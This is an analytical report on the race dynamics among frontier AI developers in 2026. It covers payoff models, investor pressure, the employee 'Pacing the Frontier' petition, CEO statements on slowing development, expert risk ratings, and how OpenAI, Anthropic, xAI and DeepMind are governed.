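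In the payoff tables, recruits who prefer careful companies raise the payoff from restraint whatever a rival does. If talented researchers are scarce enough, a company could gain more from their loyalty than it loses through delay. Freedman's remark about OpenAI's staff gives this some outside support, although it concerns people leaving rather than choosing where to work.

Amodei's evidence is weak because he gives no examples of the practices, no names of the companies that copied them and no numbers. He also runs Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for safety and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the essay. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figure for either.

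Safety frameworks are a better test of Amodei's account because their publication dates are known. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months after Anthropic's, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after, in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, and some companies have also adopted filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But governments were asking developers for safety frameworks during the same period, so imitation was not the only possible cause.

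Weaker terms can spread in the same way. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary models, developers copy whatever seems to be working for others, whether or not it is careful. Google DeepMind made its protocols depend on other companies in February 2025, OpenAI added its exception two months later, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. These dates do not prove that any of the three companies copied another, but they are no weaker as evidence of copying than the dates on which the frameworks first appeared.

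How much a practice burdens developers probably determines whether it spreads. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the burden would be no greater than it is for the rival, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. A filter or a published report meets that condition, but a long pause does not because each additional month gives competitors more time to catch up.

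Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, since others pay more attention to it, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes leading gives it more influence has a public-spirited reason to seek the lead as well as a commercial one. Its rivals cannot easily tell which reason is motivating it, and may respond to its progress by racing harder.

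### What investors reward

The stock market adds to the pressure. Altman supported the mid-September 2026 calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. He accepted that pacing would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Shares in AI companies fell that week. Martin considers the market's reaction a strong incentive against slowing down, even for leaders who sincerely want to.

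Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above $1 trillion. A developer sells shares partly to pay for computing power, so a lower price means existing owners must give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Suppose a company needs $50 billion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, it must issue new shares equal to 5 per cent of the existing ones. If news of a slowdown cuts the valuation to $800 billion, it must issue 6.25 per cent. The owners can probably accept the extra dilution, but they are likely to mind the $200 billion loss in the value of their holdings much more. Staff who are paid partly in shares lose money too.

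The fall in share prices also suggests that the developers may not be in a collective-action failure at all. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, joint restraint makes the companies better off, so believable news of it should raise their share prices. A fall fits Deadlock better, since in that game the companies earn more if they all race than if they all hold back.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. Many of the industry's listed companies make chips or run data centres, and they lose sales when developers slow down, even if the developers gain. Investors may also have doubted that the slowdown would happen, or may have sold because the warnings made AI seem more dangerous and new laws more likely. Once the developers are listed, their own share prices would be better evidence.

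Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. The cost of the delay is unknown, and it may have saved OpenAI from selling shares at a bad time, because AI shares were about to fall. Staying private may also have made caution easier, since a private company has no share price that reacts to its announcements.

Anthropic went ahead and published its own plans to list on 26 October, about six weeks later, with a voting structure that leaves public shareholders almost no control. Going ahead could give it an advantage in raising money, but it had filed confidentially before June, so it was probably following its existing plan rather than reacting to OpenAI's delay.

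## What executives, employees and experts say about the pressure

Two of the four test questions are whether decision-makers prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and whether they would race if the others held back. During 2026, the chief executives of most leading developers and more than 1,200 of their employees spoke publicly about the first question but said much less about the second.

### The July petition

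On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing it.

The petition's signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition therefore shows that the signers wanted mutual restraint to be possible, but it does not show that they already preferred it to the race.

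Some signers help set the pace themselves, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI also endorsed the petition as a company, though it said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

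Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signers by company:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. They are also weak evidence of what the other employees think, because nobody polled them and Mowshowitz believes the organisers concentrated on senior people. The only conspicuous absence he noticed among the main American developers was Elon Musk's xAI.

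The GitHub user akrolsmir counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication. Anonymous signers get no public credit, so their support is probably more sincere than an endorsement by a company's press office, although they also risk very little.

Several signers described a collective-action failure. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared an international race that no nation would win and in which "we will all lose together". Carroll's comment is also relevant to the third test question, because it implies that the racers would share the loss.

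Mowshowitz supports the petition but thinks that shifting resources towards safety would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", because customers would adopt AI more widely and buy more of it. If he is right, the companies are partly misjudging their own interests, and a well-informed board could correct that without waiting for rivals to act.

### What the chief executives endorsed in September

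The chief executives went further on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Musk endorsed it an hour later. Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. In his reply, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman wrote that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

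| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Slower improvement in capabilities, without a halt to training | Embedded evaluators immediately; limits on pace only alongside other developers, and only within the US lead over China |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Progress that is still rapid but slower than it could be | Embedded evaluators; support for national safety rules |
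| Musk (xAI) | Amodei's essay, in the words "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing specific; the details "need working through" |

Embedded evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but they do not slow it down. The parts of Amodei's plan that would limit the pace depend on other companies and governments. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he wants rules for every leading American developer so that none suffers for slowing down.

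Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore prefers that American developers all slow down rather than race each other, but only for a limited time. He also expects that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that he wants them all to slow down without changing their relative positions.

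Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the payoff tables, he now values joint restraint more than he did then.

Altman came closest to addressing the second test question. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Both remarks commit OpenAI to some precautions whatever its rivals do, but a rival could not tell from them whether OpenAI would keep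 to a slower pace once it could pull ahead by abandoning it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every developer already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, partly because it faces significant liability for harm. If he is right, restraint is already each company's best choice, and there is no collective-action problem to solve. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise said that market forces were sufficient, though Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly if they slowed development.

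Zuckerberg's argument depends on courts and customers reliably punishing unsafe development, and Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that they will. There is also disagreement inside Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the July petition. Zuckerberg's refusal makes the other leaders' position harder to test, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does has no effect while Meta declines to take part.

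Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but objected to a handful of companies controlling the process.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Martin's explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. He writes that it "seems apparent" that company leaders see things this way, though he infers this from the companies' situation rather than from anything the leaders told him. He also detects a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Someone who believes this has a reason to dismiss a permanent halt but could still want a delay.

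Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the leaders of AI companies are driven by a sincere belief that their own company should win. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on an advance copy of *The AGI Chronicles*, Kevin Roose's history of the race. Cowen reads the book's major theme as the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. He accepts that they worry about safety, but thinks they worry even more about losing. This does not alarm him, and he would like the companies to finish roughly level in a competitive market.

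Cowen offers his account as an alternative to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. It conflicts less with the prisoner's dilemma, because leaders who want above all to win can end up in one. They may still prefer that everyone race slowly, since that makes disaster less likely and leaves their odds of winning unchanged. In Cowen's account, the desire to win is what makes racing while others hold back so attractive. An ordinary fine might not weaken that desire, since, as he points out, these men already have plenty of money.

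The third explanation is that the calls for restraint are publicity. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline AI companies. The timing makes the charge somewhat plausible. The endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

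But Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse to slow down alone even if it badly wanted a joint slowdown, and so would a company in an assurance game that did not trust its rivals. A better test would be to offer the companies a joint slowdown that they could verify, because the explanations then predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | If companies could verify the slowdown | If cheating also brought a heavy penalty |
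|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Join and comply | Join and comply |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Join, but cheat unless rivals could retaliate quickly | Join and comply |
| Each leader wants his own company to win | Argue over who would be ahead at the end | Join only if the terms do not lock in a rival's lead |
| Publicity | Praise the idea and object to the terms | Oppose it |

On Cowen's account, the leading company should be the most eager to join a slowdown, because one that preserved everyone's position would preserve its lead. The companies behind would want terms that let them catch up. The heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, which counts slightly against this, since they could not all have been in the lead. But they endorsed an idea before seeing any terms that would lock in their companies' positions.

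Cowen proposes watching what companies spend on computing power. He observes that this investment was intensifying despite talk of a pause, and argues that a theory that cannot explain it has failed. Spending is better evidence than speeches, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep buying chips until an agreement bound them all, and so would companies in an assurance game that expected the others to race. Companies also use some of the chips to serve customers or run safety monitoring. Heavy investment would distinguish between the explanations only if it continued after a credible agreement had begun and went into training more capable models.

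### Why offers to slow down are cheap

Every company gains when its rivals hold back, whether or not it plans to hold back too. In the three payoff tables, a company that races gets more if its rival holds back than if its rival also races (4 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.5 instead of 2 in the assurance game, and 5 instead of 4 in Deadlock). A leader who planned to race would therefore still have a reason to call for every company to hold back, so such a call is almost no evidence of which game the company is in.

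The claim that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone is equally uninformative, because it is true in all three tables. Yet the petition's signers, the chief executives and the journalists covering them repeated this claim more often than any other.

A company that offers to slow down if others do does not have to change anything until they agree. Amodei's offer depends partly on China's progress, and any promise that required all the American developers to take part would depend on Meta. If the slowdown never happens, each company can blame the others, though some of the public may not accept that excuse. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports one observer's warning that ordinary people will hear complaints about "competitive pressure" as a refusal to stop making money. The newsletter's own view is that the companies do recognise the collective-action problem but are unlikely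 to act unless the government leads.

A statement is more informative when the speaker gives up or risks something by making it. OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock-market listing was stronger evidence than Altman's endorsement of pacing, though OpenAI had other reasons to wait. A company would also risk embarrassment by admitting outside evaluators who were free to publish their findings. Agreeing in advance to a penalty for breaking a promise would be even stronger evidence, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have no reason to accept the penalty.

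### What experts think of the race

Outside experts have less to gain from these statements than chief executives do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. They held three rounds in late 2025, and the experts rated only the risks in their own fields.

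One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states rushing to build and deploy AI for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with catastrophic meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. They considered two futures, one in which companies and governments add no new precautions and one in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective ones.

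| Risk | Average severity, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competition tied for the highest severity, and precautions cut its estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other three risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks with the highest starting figures had the most room to fall, but competition started lower than the others. The experts may therefore have considered competition comparatively manageable. But they were not told what the precautions would be, so one may have pictured a treaty and another a few voluntary standards.

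The published range for the 16.6 per cent figure, from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the panel's average, so it does not show how much the experts disagreed. Their individual estimates must have varied much more widely. If about 50 experts had rated this risk, for example, an interval of that width would imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, as large as the average.

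When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent. Specialists who study the race may be more worried about it than other people in AI, either because they know more or because worried people choose to study it. The panel was also not wholly separate from the theory of AI races. Many of the study's authors took part as experts, and one of the authors, The Anh Han, co-wrote the evolutionary models. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

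The ratings of who would suffer are relevant to the third test question. Experts generally judged AI users and the affected public to be highly or extremely vulnerable, and AI developers moderately to highly vulnerable. They expected developers to suffer through lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation rather than from the direct harm. Saeri and colleagues call the result a collective-action problem because a developer that slows down puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society at large benefits. Under the stricter definition, that is an externality. It is also a collective-action failure between developers only if their own share of the damage exceeds what they gain from racing, and the experts estimated neither amount.

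### Executives of firms that adopt AI

Executives at firms adopting AI have been more candid about the pressure than most AI developers. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries by IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. The first figure deserves more caution than the second, because IBM sells AI software and advice and benefits if customers believe that their competitors are hurrying.

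These executives described a different pressure from the one in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which firms know exactly how much each automated task saves. An executive who invests without knowing the value may be copying rivals. Copying can be safe for the executive even when it is bad for the firm, because a board is more likely to forgive a failed investment that every competitor also made than an opportunity that only its own firm missed. A board could reduce this agency problem by asking for evidence of savings before approving the next project.

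Fear of falling behind is also common in healthy markets, where it pushes firms to adopt better methods. To find a collective-action failure, researchers would have to survey executives on whether they would prefer every firm in their industry, including their own, to automate more slowly, and whether they would keep to the slower pace if they knew their competitors were doing so.

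## Ownership and control structures: what happened when they were tested

A company's investors gain when it beats its rivals, so one way to weaken the pressure to race is to give control to people who do not share the profits. OpenAI's founders put the company under a nonprofit board, and Anthropic's founders gave a trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. The law determines how much profit these people may give up and who can sue them, but not who else can pressure them into a decision, and that pressure decided the outcome at OpenAI.

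### What directors may give up

In practice, the board of a public benefit corporation has only slightly more freedom than an ordinary board to slow the company down for the public's sake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports a view among legal scholars that public benefit status is nearly redundant, because courts already defer to ordinary directors who consider interests other than stockholders'. The status matters most when the harm would fall only on outsiders, because the board then cannot argue that a delay also protects stockholders.

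The right to sue differs more. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust, describe its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

| Legal form | What the people in charge may sacrifice | Who can sue them over it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Profit now, for stockholders' benefit later | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Some profit, for the stated purpose or the people affected | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
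| Nonprofit | Any profit, for the charitable purpose | Its directors and the state attorney general |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's profit, in which the trustees have no stake | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders |

Only the attorney general represents the public. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but, as *Amoral Drift* points out, they would probably not sue trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy.

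A safety-minded investor could gain the right to sue a listed public benefit corporation by buying $2 million of its stock. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at $83, the offer price that *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives for the company's November listing. The investor would still probably lose, because courts defer to directors.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It could not raise enough money that way, so its founders created for-profit subsidiaries in which investors and staff could hold stakes, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

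Two terms limited what OpenAI's investors could gain. The first capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so a cap at that level would have taken effect only after $1.3 trillion in profit. A cap doesn't reduce an investor's gains until it is reached, so this one did little to weaken the incentive to race. The second term went further by reserving commercial rights to artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit and humanity, although investors still gained from everything OpenAI sold before developing it.

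In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its main formal power and dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them all jobs. Under this pressure, the board took Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then lost their seats.

Both had a great deal of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from purchases of staff shares and considered valuing their own holdings at zero. Microsoft's share price also fell on the news. In February 2024, the investment firm Thrive Capital completed a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed without it.

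If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, much of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit above it. Even a board that cared only about its mission therefore had a reason to give in. Its power over OpenAI was of little use while another company was ready to hire the people it wanted to restrain.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. The board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, and did not say that OpenAI was moving too fast. Staff may also have acted out of loyalty, or anger at a decision the board barely explained. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative. A board that delayed one model and explained the danger might get a different response. Some staff may leave if a company does not slow down, as Andrew Freedman suggested about OpenAI in August 2026.

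### The recapitalisation and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which would have given the nonprofit a "significant" stake but ended its control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and on 28 October 2025 both officials allowed the revised plan to proceed.

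Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, listed the main conditions in a statement of no objection:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
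- The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it. Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit also had to be off the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety goes beyond the balancing that Delaware's public benefit law requires.

Investors won ordinary shares in place of their capped returns, with about 27 per cent of the company going to Microsoft and about 47 per cent to staff and other investors. The attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge. They succeeded where the 2023 board had failed partly because they did not depend on OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's servers, so neither the staff nor Microsoft could pressure them by threatening to leave.

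The Foundation received the remaining 26 per cent or so. At a valuation of $1 trillion, and before any dilution, that stake would be worth $260 billion, so the body that is supposed to restrain OpenAI also has a large financial interest in its success. Most of the Foundation's directors could also stay on the company's board. OpenAI's managers agreed to the pauses of August and September 2026, so those pauses do not show whether the safety committee could stop managers who wanted to continue.

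Elon Musk, an early donor who by then owned a rival developer, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Donors have no right under Delaware law to enforce a charity's purpose, so Musk had to find other grounds. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) describes how both sides relied on the law of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control rather than appealing to Congress or the public. The suit did not undo the recapitalisation or remove Altman, who was still running OpenAI in September 2026 as it prepared to list its shares. Musk had the money and the motive to hold OpenAI to its promises, but as a rival he also stood to benefit if the suit merely slowed OpenAI down.

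### xAI and DeepMind

Musk's own company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 2024, according to state records. No trust or nonprofit had authority over Musk, so nobody was in a position to object. Benefit status offers little protection if the person who controls the company no longer wants the status.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. They argued that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI, and they sought a separate legal structure, considering one used by nonprofits among others. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing, and two years later merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

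### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status does not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. The company created the trust to provide that accountability.

The trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but their main power is to elect and remove most of the directors.

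Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides ownership and control among five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
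| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders hold a majority in the general vote, so they win whenever most of them agree, including in elections for the directors the trust does not choose. If they cannot agree, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders can decide the outcome. The trust's power has no end date, but the founders' majority ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

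According to Anthropic's account of the trust, "failsafe" provisions still let large supermajorities of stockholders change that power without the trustees' consent. In June 2026 these provisions prompted QOSHE's headline warning, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The October filing instead gave the decisive votes to insiders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people whose own wealth depends on Anthropic's share price can override the financially disinterested trustees.

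The founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares reduces this conflict without removing it. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If a safety delay cut the share price by a fifth, a founder who still held all of their shares would lose $4 billion, while one who had already given away 80 per cent would lose $0.8 billion. But a founder who cared about the charities that received the shares would still want those shares to keep their value.

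The trust has also been slow to use its main power. Under the 2024 charter, it would be entitled to choose a majority of directors by 2025 at the latest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts seven board seats in early October 2026, four of them the trust's. The trust's fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, had joined only in April 2026, and another, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. The trust had not yet filled the vacancy, which left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust's directors appear to have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks. They were not a majority in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

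There is no public record of Anthropic's trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting the founders. The two sides may agree, the trustees may use their influence privately, or they may avoid confrontation. Outsiders cannot tell which, partly because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops was writing. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

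One part of Anthropic's design has passed a test, because a company can evidently raise enormous sums without giving investors control, at least while they expect it to grow. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, even though its filing warned that ordinary shareholders would generally be unable to affect any vote.

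### Why companies drift towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift* credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies, in December 2023.

The original theory starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by doing something harmful, and offers $10 a share above the market price. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. In a company with many shareholders, however, this person's decision might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the outcome. Refusing to sell is then worth only $5 to the shareholder, less than the $1,000 gain from selling, so the shareholder sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even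 though they would all have preferred to reject it together, which is a collective-action failure inside a single company. Directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt the harmful strategy before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist drift by writing the social purpose into the charter, giving some shares more votes, or entrenching the board. Anthropic has done something close to all three. Its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so no hostile bidder can win a general vote against them, and they cannot use the excuse that their decision makes no difference.

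*Amoral Drift* argues that these defences guard against the wrong people, because the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold valuable equity and also provide something the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders can only vote, sue or sell, but a team of researchers can leave and a cloud provider can withhold computing power, whatever voting rights the charter gives them. AI developers are especially exposed because they need scarce staff and vast amounts of computing power, and young companies can rarely pay for either entirely in cash.

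Anthropic's listing added to these ties. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and cut the further financing it might have to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to buy that equipment, bought about $1 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic would have to keep paying during a long slowdown, and the founders' special share does not let them cancel a contract.

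The argument has several weaknesses. Employees do not always want more speed. Amodei says some joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and almost a tenth of its staff signed the July petition on pacing. A company is also less exposed to its suppliers when it has several. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2023, whereas Anthropic buys from competing companies, none of which could halt its work as easily. OpenAI's drift was also partly reversible, since the attorneys general restored the nonprofit's control after the company announced a plan to end it. Research on foundation-owned firms in other industries suggests that a firm with a nonprofit owner can preserve its mission and still make money, although none of those firms was in a race like the one in AI.

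In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter criticize these structures from the other direction, objecting that self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. They found only one earlier company with such guardians, Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and judge that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The comparison is a useful warning that when investors can't control a body, there may be no one to correct its mistakes. But it rests on a single company, and ice cream posed no technical danger that might justify giving up profit. If Fried and Reiter are right, making the guardians even more independent would not solve the problem that *Amoral Drift* describes.

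### Strine's case for rules from outside

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks companies need better boards but doubts that boards alone are enough. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), an article on companies that sell or use AI, he compares the market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive. He blames the pressure partly on large institutional investors, who demand quick returns even though the people whose savings they manage also suffer, as workers, taxpayers and consumers, from the harm companies cause. He also rejects the idea that stockholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everybody else. Companies selling tobacco, asbestos and opioids paid out profits for years and never fully compensated the people they hurt.

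Strine would begin with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. Ignorance of how the system works would be no defence. Later, the law could excuse a company that had reliable evidence that its AI was safer than human judgement alone. If a subsidiary could not pay, the claim would pass up to a parent company that could, and if necessary to individual investors. Strine also wants rich countries to coordinate their rules so that companies cannot avoid them by moving to a more lenient country, and limits on corporate political spending so that companies do not write the rules themselves.

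He wants directors to be able to explain exactly how their company makes money from AI. He would also stop basing pay on sales alone and turn the board's pay committee into one that hears employees' concerns about the technology. The last two changes address the superstakeholder problem more directly than another class of shares would, because they affect what staff gain from moving fast and let them object without resigning.

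His external proposals have the advantage of applying to every company in the market. A large enough expected liability would work like a penalty for racing, whereas a nonprofit board or trust at one company does not change its rival's payoffs.

Liability still has the limits that Askell and colleagues described, since some harms are too diffuse or too large for a lawsuit to remedy. Strict liability is therefore better suited to harms such as unfair loan decisions or driverless car crashes, which are among Strine's examples, than to a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to sue. The industry would also fiercely resist making individual investors liable.

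### Effect on rivals

In Gan's model, if a trust or nonprofit actually makes its own company slow down, rivals slow down somewhat too. But Anthropic does not intend to use its freedom to slow down unilaterally, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing.

This weakens the theory that shareholders cause the race. Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or remove the trust's directors, yet the company still says it cannot slow down alone. The remaining pressure must come from competitors, from the staff and suppliers they could attract, or from the founders' belief that Anthropic should be in front. Changing who holds the votes does little about competitors or their ability to attract staff and suppliers, and founder control lets the founders keep acting on their belief.

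A leader who cares more about being ahead than the shareholders do may race when the shareholders would prefer joint restraint. If that leader also holds a permanent voting majority, the shareholders cannot correct the mistake. Anthropic's trustees could in principle do so, since they choose most of the directors and have no financial stake in the result, but they would have to fill their seats and be willing to confront the founders.

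Ownership could also reduce competitive pressure if one developer holds a stake in another. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, so it loses somewhat less when Anthropic wins. A large enough stake would reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. But the $10 billion of shares that Google bought in November amounts to less than 1 per cent of Anthropic at the offer price, and Anthropic has no matching stake in Google.

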